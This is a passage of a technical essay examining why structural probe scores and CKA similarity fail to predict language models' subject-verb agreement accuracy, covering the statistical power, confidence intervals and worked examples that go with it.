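A model might do better on the sentences whose structure it represents well, even if models with higher tree scores are no more accurate overall. Agarwal and colleagues tested this for each model on each of BLiMP's 67 test suites by comparing the tree scores of sentences from pairs the model got right with those from pairs it got wrong.

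In 26 suites, at least one model had significantly higher tree scores for the pairs it got right, but five or more models did in only 8 suites. Some of these comparisons included few errors, since a model that scores 98% on a suite of 1,000 pairs gets only 20 wrong. The tree score is also coarse for short sentences, and for the sentence about the guests it can only be a multiple of one sixth.

In a more focused test, Agarwal and colleagues examined one edge per sentence. For subject-verb agreement, they used the edge between the verb and its subject, such as "guests – donate". They chose the two agreement suites that had been hardest for earlier models. One has relative clauses, and the other has prepositional phrases, as in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina". They also tested two suites of sentences with a gap, using the edge between the question word and its verb.

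Many of the agreement sentences were unusable. In a sentence with "have alarmed", for example, "have" agrees with the subject, but the standard tree links the subject to "alarmed". Removing such cases left 345 of 1,000 pairs in the suite with relative clauses and 236 in the other.

Each pair had two yes-or-no outcomes: whether the structural probe found the edge, and whether the model preferred the correct sentence. In three of the four suites, these outcomes matched in about 40% to 60% of pairs for most models. The head-word probe led to the same conclusion.

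### What a match rate of 40% to 60% means

A match is either two successes or two failures. If the probe is right on a share p of the items, the model is right on a share q, and the two have nothing to do with each other, then the expected match rate is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose the probe is right on 60% of the items and the model on 70%. They would both be right on 42% of items and both wrong on 12%, which gives a match rate of 54%. The same formula gives quite different values for other accuracies:

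| Probe right | Model right | Match rate without any link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 70% | 54% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 30% | 70% | 42% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

Agarwal and colleagues describe the two outcomes as weakly aligned. If the accuracies are similar to those in the first three rows, match rates of 40% to 60% are about what one would see with no alignment, but they don't rule out a weak link. In the first row, a match rate of 60% would be 6 points above the rate expected with no alignment, and the sampling error with 236 pairs is about 3 points. To distinguish a weak link from none, one would have to compare each model's match rate with the rate expected from its own two accuracies.

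The last row shows why high match rates can mislead. Agarwal and colleagues note that outcomes generally matched less often in harder suites. This could happen even if the probe and model were unrelated, because the match rate expected by chance falls towards 50% as two high accuracies fall. The suite with better results than the other three may simply have been easier.

### What the tree leaves out

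A dependency tree contains no information about grammatical number. "The guest who conceals every waiter donates" has the same tree as the version with "guests". A probe could therefore get a perfect tree score from vectors that don't encode whether the subject is singular or plural. A model could also choose the right verb without encoding the tree. In the example sentences from the two agreement suites, the subject is the first noun, so tracking that noun's number would be enough.

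The probe and the accuracy test also use vectors from different positions, at least in the 21 decoders. A decoder's probabilities for "donate" and "donates" come from its vector at the previous word, "waiter". The probe predicts the subject-verb edge using the vector at "donate", which the model computes only after it has received that word. A model could connect the verb to its subject at that point and still have given the wrong form a higher probability one word earlier. The layers differ too, since the readout uses the last layer and most of the probes used one from the first half.

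The probes are also less reliable on the sentences that make agreement difficult. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested structural probes on 80,000 generated sentences, using BERT-large and two of the 32 models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. The probes strongly favoured links between nearby words. When adverbs separated the subject from the verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb edge by about 40 percentage points.

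When a short phrase put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe (a version of the structural probe) tended to link the verb to that noun and produced more wrong trees than right ones. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Most edges in the training text connect neighbouring words, which may bias the probe towards short edges. The model may also store the structure in a form that no linear map can recover, or may not represent it fully.

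They also found that the polar probe did worse when the nearby noun had the same number as the subject, probably because that noun would also have fitted the verb. But a matching noun helps a model choose the verb form, as it did for Marvin and Linzen's LSTM. So among sentences that differ only in the number of the second noun, those where it matches the subject should have lower tree scores but higher accuracy.

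In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) split the tree score by type of edge. In BERT, structural probes recovered a verb's objects better than its subject. Three properties explained 74% of the variation in score across 42 edge types. Two concerned how far apart the words usually are, and the third was the variety of words at the upper end of the edge. A whole-tree score thus combines easy and difficult edges, and it gives the subject-verb edge no more weight than the edge between "the" and "guests".

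The move from newspaper text to BLiMP's artificial sentences is another possible weakness. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) showed that probes rely partly on semantic cues, and BLiMP's sentences are often odd in meaning. But Agarwal and colleagues found that tree scores on BLiMP were in a similar range to those on newspaper text, so the probes did transfer on average. Because these scores cover whole trees, they are weaker evidence of transfer for the long subject-verb edges that matter here.

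Agarwal and colleagues did not alter any representations to see whether the output changed. They explain that their results were mostly negative, so there was no correlation whose cause they could investigate. But this test could still have been informative. All 32 models might use the subject-verb edge and make their remaining errors for other reasons, such as unfamiliar verbs. Changing the edge would then change the output even though tree scores and accuracy were unrelated across models. The effect could also be partial. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, found that the parts of GPT-2 that track subjects only partly control its predictions.

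The practical conclusion of the 32-model study still holds up well. Tree scores are not a substitute for minimal-pair tests when comparing how good models are at English grammar. The broader claim, that these probes fail to reveal a model's latent knowledge of syntax, is harder to support because it treats minimal-pair accuracy as the measure of that knowledge, and the probes measured something that agreement may not need.

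### Responses and wider evidence in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the 32-model comparison yet. The closest thing to a reply is Chen and Chin's *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026). They take the result to mean that probes and behavioural tests measure different aspects of syntactic knowledge, and argue that dependency trees miss some of the syntax encoded in a model's vectors.

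Their evidence comes from questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In "him to eat", "him eat" and "he ate", the pronoun is one edge from the verb in the syntax tree, so a probe that recovered only tree distances should give the same distance for all three. Chen and Chin trained structural probes on 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In most layers of every model, the distance was longest for "him to eat" and shortest for "he ate". The word "to" could explain why the distance was longer for "him to eat" than for "him eat", but not why it was shorter for "he ate", because the pronoun is right next to the verb in both "him eat" and "he ate".

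Chen and Chin explain the pattern with a theory in which clauses are built in stages, and words completed in the same stage are more closely connected. Agreement is an obvious alternative explanation, since only "he ate" has a subject form with a tensed verb. To test this, they replaced the model's internal vector for the main verb, for example swapping "expect" for "think", while leaving the words of the question unchanged. In 8 of the 13 models, this shifted the distances for two pairs of words in the directions the theory predicts.

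If models represent more syntax than a dependency tree contains, tree scores may have failed to predict accuracy because they left some of it out. Chen and Chin did not test this. Their intervention changed distances between internal vectors, and they leave open whether the model's behaviour depends on those distances. The differences were also modest, at about 5% to 20% of the usual distance between the two words. The choice of target does matter for probes in general, though. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, found that probes for grammaticality can beat sentence probabilities on BLiMP in larger models.

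In a systematic review, Graichen and colleagues classified 147 probing studies by whether the probe had recovered syntactic information. It had in 85% of them, and this rate varied little across grammatical phenomena. Behavioural accuracy varied much more. On BLiMP, the median model scored below 75% on phenomena such as quantifiers and argument structure (which objects a verb can take, for example), much worse than on agreement. If probing success tracked accuracy, we would expect probes to fail more often on the phenomena where models score lower.

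Graichen and colleagues see the mismatch as further support for the 32-model study, but it is weaker evidence. Each probing study counts as a success, a failure or a mixed result based on its reported findings, and a probe that barely beats its baseline may count the same as one that is nearly perfect. The comparison could therefore miss large differences between phenomena. Graichen and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers are more likely to publish successes, which would raise the success rate for every phenomenon and shrink the differences further.

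## How much a missing correlation shows

A correlation that is not statistically significant may be zero, or it may be real but too weak for the study to detect. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that recovering syntax with linear probes "does not at all predict" how well models do on targeted tests. Prasad and colleagues more cautiously write only that they found no evidence for their hypothesis. Both studies include enough numbers to calculate which relationships they can rule out.

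### What 32 models can rule out

A 95% confidence interval shows which true correlations are reasonably compatible with the data. Agarwal and colleagues report adjusted R² instead of correlations, but the conversion is short. For the structural probe and the whole of BLiMP, adjusted R² is 0.049:

1. Undo the adjustment for the number of predictors: R² = 1 − (1 − 0.049) × 30/31 = 0.080.
2. Take the square root and give it the sign of the slope: r = 0.28.
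3. Apply Fisher's transformation, which makes the sampling error roughly normal: z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) = 0.29.
4. The standard error of z is 1/√(32 − 3) = 0.186, so the interval for z is 0.29 ± 1.96 × 0.186, or −0.07 to 0.65.
5. Reverse the transformation: the interval for r is −0.07 to 0.57.

As a check, we can compute t = r√(30/(1 − r²)) = 1.61, which gives p = 0.117, the same value as in the study. The table shows the same calculation for subject-verb agreement, where adjusted R² is 0.007 and the slope is negative. The last column gives the interval for the slope.

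| Accuracy on | r | 95% interval for r | Change in accuracy for 10 more points of tree score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole benchmark | 0.28 | −0.07 to 0.57 | −0.4 to 3.0 points |
| Subject-verb agreement | −0.20 | −0.51 to 0.16 | −3.1 to 0.9 points |

The result for the whole benchmark allows for a useful relationship, since a correlation of 0.57 would mean that tree scores explain about a third of the variation in accuracy. The agreement result is much worse for the hypothesis, because correlations above 0.16 fit the data poorly and a correlation of 0.16 would explain less than 3% of the variation.

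The study also had limited power, which is the chance of detecting a real relationship. With 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would fail to detect it about 60% of the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 85 models.

### What the relative-clause study can rule out

In the priming study, D measures how strongly a model groups relative clauses together. For unreduced object relative clauses, the coefficient of D was −0.007 with a standard error of 0.098, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.20 to 0.19. An increase of one unit in D could therefore go with anything from a fall in accuracy of 20 percentage points to a rise of 19.

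That rules out more than it seems to, because the models' values of D were probably much closer together than one unit. The same regression gives an estimate of their spread, since a predictor with less spread has a larger standard error. Layer size was scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and its standard error was 0.007. If the predictors are only weakly correlated, the standard deviation of D is about 0.007/0.098 = 0.07. Most models would then lie within a range of D about 0.3 wide, and accuracy would differ by at most about 6 points from one end of that range to the other.

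Accuracy rose by about 16 points from the smallest layer size to the largest. An increase of one standard deviation in layer size corresponded to a 5.7-point difference in accuracy, and the same increase in D to a difference of at most 1.3 points. For the other three structures, the estimated upper limits for D were 0.6 to 1.2 points. The 2019 result is therefore fairly strong evidence that D, as measured, had little to do with agreement accuracy.

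### Noise in the measurements

Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability is the share of the measured variation between models that reflects real differences. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, the probe score has a reliability of 0.6 and accuracy has a reliability of 0.7. The expected measured correlation is 0.5 × √0.42 = 0.32, just below the threshold for significance with 32 models. Correcting for the same reliabilities would raise the upper limit for the whole benchmark from 0.57 to nearly 0.9, and the one for subject-verb agreement from 0.16 to 0.25.

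Neither study reports the reliability of its measures. BLiMP as a whole probably has enough test items, since its 67,000 pairs give a sampling error of only about 0.15 percentage points at 80% accuracy. The reliability of the probe scores is more doubtful, because Agarwal and colleagues found only a moderate correlation across models between the structural probe and the head-word probe, although both are designed to recover the same trees. The correlation may be lower partly because the head-word probe must also find the direction of each edge.

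D may be noisier still, because it is a ratio of two averages that each depend on training with only 20 sentences. If half of its variation were noise, the upper limit of 1.3 points per standard deviation would rise to about 1.9. That is only a third of the effect of layer size, so accounting for noise alone is unlikely to make the hypothesis viable.

### Narrow ranges and ceilings

A correlation with accuracy also requires accuracy to vary between models. In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (2019), the source of the LSTMs in the priming study, models trained on at least 10 million words averaged over 99% accuracy when the verb was next to its subject. With so little variation, even the internal property responsible for the right answers could hardly correlate with accuracy. On the harder sentences with object relative clauses, accuracy levelled off at around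 70%, so its range was limited there too.

A narrow range in the internal measure has a similar effect. If a group of models has a fraction u of the usual spread in tree scores, a correlation of r shrinks to

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With half the usual spread, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.28. The slope stays the same on average but its standard error grows, so it helps to report slopes with their intervals as well as correlations.

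The 32 models' accuracy scores on the whole benchmark spanned only about 8 percentage points. Repeating the study with newer models would narrow the range further for agreement, because their scores on English pairs are already close to perfect. A useful repeat would need harder sentences or deliberately weaker models.

### Models from the same family

All the intervals so far treat the 32 models as independent, but the models come from about 13 families, with five versions of Llama and four each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5. Models in the same family have similar designs and often similar training data, so they may have similar tree scores and similar accuracy for reasons unrelated to syntax.

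In the extreme case, where members of a family are interchangeable, the study has 13 data points instead of 32, and the interval for the whole benchmark widens from [−0.07, 0.57] to [−0.32, 0.72]. The right interval is probably between these two.

Families can also make a correlation look more certain than it is. For anaphor agreement, the structural probe's correlation with accuracy is 0.54, with a p-value of about 0.001 before correction for multiple tests. With 13 independent data points, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.06.

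The priming study has a similar problem, since its 75 LSTMs were trained on only 15 different texts, with five layer sizes for each. Prasad and colleagues accounted for the training text in their analyses of priming, but not in the regression on agreement accuracy. Their interval of −0.20 to 0.19 may therefore be somewhat too narrow.

### Model size as a common cause

Larger models tend to be better at many things, so two measures can be correlated without being directly connected. If size had a correlation of 0.6 with both tree scores and accuracy, it would produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between the two, just enough to be significant with 32 models.

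Size can also hide a relationship. The correlation between tree score (x) and accuracy (y) among models of equal size (s) is

r_xy·s = (r_xy − r_xs × r_ys) / √((1 − r_xs²)(1 − r_ys²))

Suppose larger models were more accurate (r_ys = 0.6) but had lower tree scores (r_xs = −0.4). A correlation of 0.33 between tree score and accuracy among models of equal size would then appear as zero across the full set. These numbers are invented, but the 32 models do differ greatly in size, and the regressions don't control for it.

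When Agarwal and colleagues added the control probe to the regression for subject-verb agreement, the structural probe's coefficient went from −0.108 to −0.047. More than half of the apparent negative relationship therefore overlapped with the control probe's measure, which was not meant to involve syntax.

Adjusting for size is not always right either. If larger models are more accurate because they represent grammar better, holding size constant removes part of the effect researchers are looking for. This risk was small in the priming study, because D rose by only 0.008 for each standard deviation of layer size. Even if the slope of accuracy on D were at its upper limit of 0.19, that rise would account for only about 0.15 of the 5.7 points that larger layers added.

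The form of the adjustment also makes the estimate for D less precise. The regression models accuracy as rising in a straight line from 100 to 1,600 units, but *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax* reports improvement only up to 400. A straight line fits that pattern badly and leaves more variation unexplained.

### Many tests at once

Agarwal and colleagues corrected for testing 13 phenomena, which also makes real relationships harder to find. With the correction, a correlation for one phenomenon has to reach about 0.5, instead of 0.35, to count as statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.4, the chance of detecting it would fall from roughly 60% to roughly 25%.

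They applied the correction to each probe separately, although the three syntax probes add up to 39 tests. Correcting for all 39 would raise the structural probe's p-value for anaphor agreement from 0.019 to about 0.06. The orthogonal probe's p-value would rise from 0.002 to 0.006 and stay significant. The overlap between families casts more doubt on that result than the number of tests does, because with 13 independent data points the p-value would be about 0.02 even before correction.

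### Averages that hide opposite changes

A model's overall accuracy can also stay the same while its behaviour changes a great deal. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tracked subject-verb agreement through the training of small Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten versions with different random starting weights and training data order. The test sentences were either simple ("The athlete knows") or had a second noun before the verb ("The athlete near the bikes knows").

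Average accuracy changed little until between training steps 256 and 512, then rose, more gradually in the smaller models. Accuracy in the separate conditions followed a quite different pattern. When choosing between "is" and "are", the models at first almost always preferred "is", which is about two and a half times as common in the training data. Between roughly steps 128 and 512, accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects on their own or with a plural second noun. Over the same period, it fell sharply for singular subjects with a plural second noun, because the models had begun to match the verb to the nearest noun. Accuracy improved in every condition only later.

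An idealised version of this change shows why the average can miss it:

| Subject | Second noun | Always choosing "is" | Matching the nearest noun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular | Singular | 100% | 100% |
| Singular | Plural | 100% | 0% |
| Plural | Singular | 0% | 0% |
| Plural | Plural | 0% | 100% |
| Average | | 50% | 50% |

Suppose an internal measure rises as models move from the first rule to the second. It would correlate positively with accuracy in the last condition, negatively with accuracy in the second condition, and not at all with average accuracy. A study that used only average accuracy would report no relationship, even though the measure tracked a major change in how the models chose verbs.

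Other verbs showed the reverse pattern, since "know" and "admire" are more common than "knows" and "admires". With these verbs, the models first preferred the plural form and then became worse at plural subjects followed by a singular noun. Pooling "is" and "are" with other verbs would therefore cancel out even more of the change.

The scoring method also affected measured accuracy. Some singular verbs are two tokens long, while their plural forms are only one. When Michaelov and Arnett averaged the log probability over tokens instead of summing it, the two-token singular form scored higher than the plural every time after the early stages of training. Averaging therefore makes accuracy on these verbs a poor measure of agreement.

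They describe their analysis as exploratory, and it covers only second nouns in prepositional phrases. It also compares stages of training, while the probe study compares finished models. But finished models can differ in the same way if some have moved further beyond simple rules than others, so the 32-model results would be worth splitting by whether each noun is singular or plural.

### A more informative test

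A null result is most useful when researchers decide in advance how small a relationship must be to no longer matter. If they set that threshold at a correlation of 0.2 and observed a correlation of zero, they would still need about 97 independent models for the 95% interval to run from −0.2 to 0.2. Planning a single test on agreement would avoid the loss of power from testing 13 phenomena.

The models should differ enough in accuracy, ideally without differing much in size. Researchers could train many models of the same size and vary how often the training text contains attractors. Test sentences on which most models score between about 60% and 90% would avoid a ceiling effect. Splitting the sentences into two halves and measuring everything on each half would show how reliable the measures are. Reporting results separately for each combination of singular and plural nouns would reveal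 any opposite patterns.

The internal measure should concern the subject's number at the point where the model predicts the verb, not the whole tree. A second measure that ought to correlate with accuracy, such as the average gap in log probability between the two verb forms, would help as a check. If that correlation were missing too, the cause would probably be too narrow a range of models or too much noise. Layer size happened to serve as this kind of check in the priming study, where its effect was clear in the regression.

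The 50 Pythia models that Michaelov and Arnett used would be an easy place to start. They come in five sizes, and comparing only models of the same size would remove size as a common cause. If the pooled correlation from those comparisons were zero, its interval would run from about −0.29 to 0.29. That is only slightly narrower than the interval from 32 unrelated models, so ruling out a modest relationship would still take a larger set.

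## Why a similarity score can stay high while the output changes

A similarity score could fail to predict agreement accuracy even with thousands of models and no measurement error. Two sets of representations can be almost identical by the usual scores and still lead to different verbs, because the scores and the readout depend on different parts of the vectors.

The choice between "swims" and "swim" depends on d · h, where h is the final hidden state and d is the difference between the two verbs' output vectors, u_swims − u_swim. This value depends only on how far h extends in the direction of d (its projection on d). If h contains 4,000 numbers, it can move in 3,999 independent directions at right angles to d without affecting the choice. A similarity score compares hidden states across all 4,000 directions and gives the most weight to those in which they vary most, which may not include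 d.

### How linear CKA weights directions

Linear CKA, the most common version, compares two models' tables of vectors, X and Y, with a row for each of n sentences. After subtracting the mean from each column, the score is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced the score as a way to compare neural networks and gave an equivalent recipe that is easier to picture. Take the dot product of every pair of rows in X, which gives a sentence-by-sentence table of similarities, and do the same for Y. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables, treated as long lists of numbers.

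Their third version of the formula makes the weighting explicit:

CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j (a_i · b_j)² / (√(Σ_i λ_i²) · √(Σ_j μ_j²))

The principal components of X are the directions in which its rows vary, ordered from most variance to least. λ_i is proportional to the variance along component i, and a_i is the vector of the sentences' values along that component, scaled to length 1. μ_j and b_j are the same quantities for Y. The similarity score therefore weights the overlap between two components in proportion to the product of their variances.

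### A worked example

Suppose each hidden state has only two coordinates:

h = (2a, b)

The value of b is +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. The value of a is also +1 or −1, but it stands for something unrelated to agreement, such as the sentence's topic. All four combinations are equally common. Let d be (0, 1), so that d · h = b and the model always chooses the right verb.

Now delete the number feature, so that every state becomes (2a, 0). The CKA between the old and new states is easy to compute by hand:

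1. XᵀX is n times a matrix with 4 and 1 on the diagonal, so its norm is n√17.
2. YᵀY is n times a matrix with 4 and 0 on the diagonal, so its norm is 4n.
3. YᵀX is the same matrix as YᵀY, so its squared norm is 16n².
4. CKA = 16n² / (n√17 · 4n) = 4/√17 ≈ 0.97.

Since d · h is now 0 for every sentence, the two verb forms receive equal scores. The slightest bias towards one form would make the model choose it every time, which is correct for half of the sentences. Accuracy has fallen from 100% to 50%, while the similarity score has barely changed.

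The sentence-by-sentence tables help explain the high score. Before the deletion, the dot product of two states is 5 if they match on both features, 3 if they differ only in number, −3 if they differ only in topic and −5 if they differ in both. Afterwards, the four values are 4, 4, −4 and −4. The deletion preserves the broad pattern, in which sentences on the same topic are similar.

More unrelated variation raises the score further. If the unrelated feature has size s instead of 2, CKA after the deletion is s²/√(s⁴ + 1), or about 0.999 for s = 5. Having many unrelated features also raises the score, even if each is no larger than the number feature. With k independent unrelated features of that size, CKA after deleting the number feature is √(k/(k + 1)), or 0.995 for k = 100.

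The table compares this deletion with four other changes to the same states. The last column shows the results with a new readout fitted to the changed states.

| Change | New state | CKA with the original | Accuracy with the original readout | Accuracy with the best readout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete number | (2a, 0) | 0.97 | 50% | 50% |
| Reverse number | (2a, −b) | 1 | 0% | 100% |
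| Swap the coordinates | (b, 2a) | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Enlarge number fourfold | (2a, 4b) | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the unrelated feature | (0, b) | 0.24 | 100% | 100% |

The two changes with a perfect similarity score reduce accuracy to 50% or below under the original readout. Agreement is unharmed by the two changes with the lowest scores. For example, CKA is 0.47 when the number feature grows fourfold, but dividing the second coordinate of every word's output vector by 4 restores the original probabilities exactly.

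Deleting the unrelated feature is more likely to affect the output, because the model may use that feature to choose other words. A low similarity score could therefore correctly indicate that the model's output has changed somewhere, even though its choice between "swims" and "swim" has not.

### Rotation and the readout

Reversing the sign of a coordinate and swapping two coordinates are both orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections). These preserve all distances and angles between the vectors, so they don't change the CKA score. Shifting all vectors by the same amount or scaling them uniformly doesn't change it either.

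These invariances make sense for comparing two separately trained models. The order of a network's units is arbitrary, and two networks that start from different random weights have no reason to use the same axes. Each network also learns a readout for its own axes. If R is a rotation, then

(Ru) · (Rh) = u · h

so rotating the states and the output vectors together leaves every probability unchanged. A fixed readout doesn't rotate with the states. It computes u · (Rh), which can take any value between −‖u‖‖h‖ and +‖u‖‖h‖, depending on the rotation.

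A CKA of 1 between two models therefore means that some readout could give one model the same outputs as the other, but its actual readout may produce different ones. For the same reason, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* advises against using representational measures to compare outputs. For example, a measure that ignores the order of columns would treat a model that always outputs "swims" as identical to one that always outputs "swim".

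A score that ignored every invertible linear transformation would also ignore the fourfold enlargement, which a matching readout can undo. Kornblith and colleagues decided against such a score for two reasons. First, if the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are sentences, it generally gives the same value for any pair of models. Second, training depends on the scale of features, and networks trained from different starting weights tend to agree on which features are large.

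The experiments in "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" support weighting by variance. They tested whether each score could match layers in one image network to the corresponding layers in another, using ten networks with the same design. CKA was right 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the average correlation from canonical correlation analysis, which ignores invertible linear transformations, 1.4%. On Transformers, all the scores did reasonably well. Weighting by variance evidently helps match layers, but a layer can be easy to recognise from its largest features even if it has lost a small one.

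### An average over many possible tasks

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) connects CKA more directly to readouts. Suppose we label every sentence with a number, fit the best linear readout of these labels from X and another from Y, and measure how well the two readouts' outputs agree. If we average this agreement over many random labellings and scale it to a maximum of 1, the result is linear CKA. The proof assumes that the labels of different sentences are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the fitting penalises large weights.

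The subject's number is only one of these labellings. In the worked example, the two readouts' agreement on number is 0, because number can't be recovered from the edited states, but the average is still 0.97. The unrelated feature has a variance of 4, and because of the penalty on large weights, the readout from the original states gives a signal four times as strong for that feature as for number. The comparison squares that ratio, so the unrelated feature gets 16 times as much weight as number.

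Harvey and colleagues suggest choosing one task in advance when researchers have a specific hypothesis. If the task is to decode the subject's number, the score would fall after the deletion in the worked example but not after the reversal, because it relies on a new readout fitted to each set of states, not the readout the model uses.

Procrustes distance is stricter than CKA. It rotates one set of vectors to lie as close as possible to the other and measures the remaining gap. A small gap guarantees that the best readouts agree closely on average, but they can also agree closely when the gap is not small. Deleting number gives a Procrustes score of 2/√5 ≈ 0.89, written as a cosine so that 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.97 for CKA. The Procrustes score is somewhat more sensitive to the deletion, though many researchers would still call 0.89 high.

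A high CKA can also come from having too few sentences. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) cites a finding that CKA is biased towards its maximum when there are few samples and many dimensions. For two tables of independent random numbers, each with n rows (sentences) and p columns (dimensions), the expected score is roughly p/(p + n). With 500 sentences and 4,000 dimensions, it would be about 0.89. With so many random columns, all pairs of sentences are about equally far apart in both tables, and this shared pattern raises the score. Real models concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so the bias should be smaller for them. Corrected estimators also exist.

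### Variance and importance

The worked example assumes that grammatical number accounts for little of the variance. A high similarity score would be more reassuring if training gave each feature variance in proportion to its importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether it does by training networks to compute several features that mattered equally for the output.

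In the simplest experiment, the network had to report an easy feature (the value of one of its 32 binary inputs) and a hard feature (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). By the end of training, it was perfectly accurate on both for new inputs, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Learning the hard feature even increased the variance of the easy one.

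Part of the difference came from the order in which the network learned the features. When Lampinen and colleagues trained it on the hard feature first, the difference shrank but did not disappear. Another part probably arose because a complex feature can be computed in many ways, so a network can spread it over several patterns. Features that were rarer in the training data also accounted for less variance, even when accuracy on them was perfect.

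In one experiment, Lampinen and colleagues generated English sentences from a grammar and trained Transformers to answer questions about them, such as which noun was the subject and whether a noun was singular or plural. In layers near the output, the nouns' identity explained much more of the variance in the representations than their grammatical number did. The researchers suggest that this is because a noun's identity has many possible values and its number has only two. The proportions may differ in a language model, since these Transformers answered explicit questions instead of predicting the next word. But a language model also has to distinguish many more nouns than grammatical numbers.

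A network can use a feature even if that feature has low variance. In the network with 32 inputs, adding a multiple of the hard feature's direction to the hidden states reversed the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the easy one. Because the hard feature was small, this took a smaller change than reversing the answers about the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two largest principal components, the network remained perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. It stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. This is similar to the deletion in the worked example, except that training produced these features.

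They also compared networks with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates tables of distances between inputs and works much like CKA. Two networks that both computed hard features could score as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. In such cases, ranking the networks by similarity partly reversed their ranking by function.

The bias towards simple features has exceptions. In one task, image networks with shortcut connections between layers favoured shape over colour, although colour was easier to learn. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slightly reversed the bias in some small networks. Still, *Representation biases* (2025) notes that other researchers have found similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data, so variance is generally a poor guide to a feature's importance.

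### Lowering the score without changing the output

The opposite failure, a low score for representations that work equally well, also occurs outside small invented examples. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving a subset of the vectors, even a single one, far enough in any one direction can greatly reduce CKA. With 1,000 states like those in the worked example, moving one state ever further away reduces CKA towards 0.0012 but changes agreement accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. If the move is at right angles to all the weights in the next layer, it changes no output.

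One test used the last hidden layer of an image classifier. A linear classifier could sort 10,000 of the layer's vectors by category with more than 90% accuracy. All the vectors of one category were then moved away from the rest without crossing the boundaries between categories. CKA between the original and altered vectors quickly fell towards 0, although the same linear classifier was still more than 90% accurate.

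In these tests, they moved the vectors by hand. Next, they retrained a network to produce whatever CKA values they asked for while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. The targets were for similarity between layers of the same network:

| Target for the similarity between layers | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| As high as possible between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
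| As high as possible between all layers | 85.5% |
| As low as possible between all layers | 85.4% |

The researchers also trained networks whose similarity charts looked like a Christmas tree and a carrot, with accuracy above 85%. In the network trained for high similarity between all layers, they found that training had moved a group of vectors from one category away from the others. This method is much the same as the one in their proof, although they had not specified it in training.

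High scores could be misleading. The early layers of a normally trained network had fairly high CKA with the early layers of two other networks, one untrained and one trained on random labels. But the three networks' features in these layers looked very different and were not equally useful for classification.

Davari and colleagues set out to manipulate the score, so their experiments show what is possible more than what is common. They say that some of these changes may not arise in many applications, and they do not want to discredit earlier work with CKA. They mainly recommend using several measures together, especially for models whose training is not fully known.

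### When a function fixes the representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, asked when one should expect representation and function to go together. They studied networks simple enough to analyse completely, with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step:

h = W₁x, ŷ = W₂h

In a two-layer linear network, an input x produces the hidden state h = W₁x and the output ŷ = W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden states but not the product W₂W₁, so every output stays the same.

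Braun and colleagues grouped the networks that fit the training data as well as possible into four overlapping types, according to what else they minimise. In the table, "size" means the sum of squared entries.

| Type of solution | What else it minimises | Does the training data fix the similarities between hidden states? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | No |
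| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden states plus size of W₂ | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Yes |

For general and least-squares solutions, the hidden states are almost arbitrary. Braun and colleagues found a solution whose hidden states formed the outline of an elephant while the outputs remained correct. For the two minimum-norm types, the training data determines the hidden states up to a rotation or reflection. Any two solutions of the same minimum-norm type therefore have a CKA of 1, although the two types can differ.

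They then asked what might favour the minimum-norm solutions. Good performance on new data does not, because it depends only on the overall map. Robustness to noise in the input does not either, for the same reason. Robustness to noise in the weights does, and a network with a single feature is enough to see why. Let the first layer multiply the feature by q and the second layer multiply it by 1/q, so that the output is correct for any q. A random error in the second weight reaches the output multiplied by q, and one in the first weight reaches it multiplied by 1/q. With suitably scaled noise, the expected squared error grows with

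q² + 1/q²

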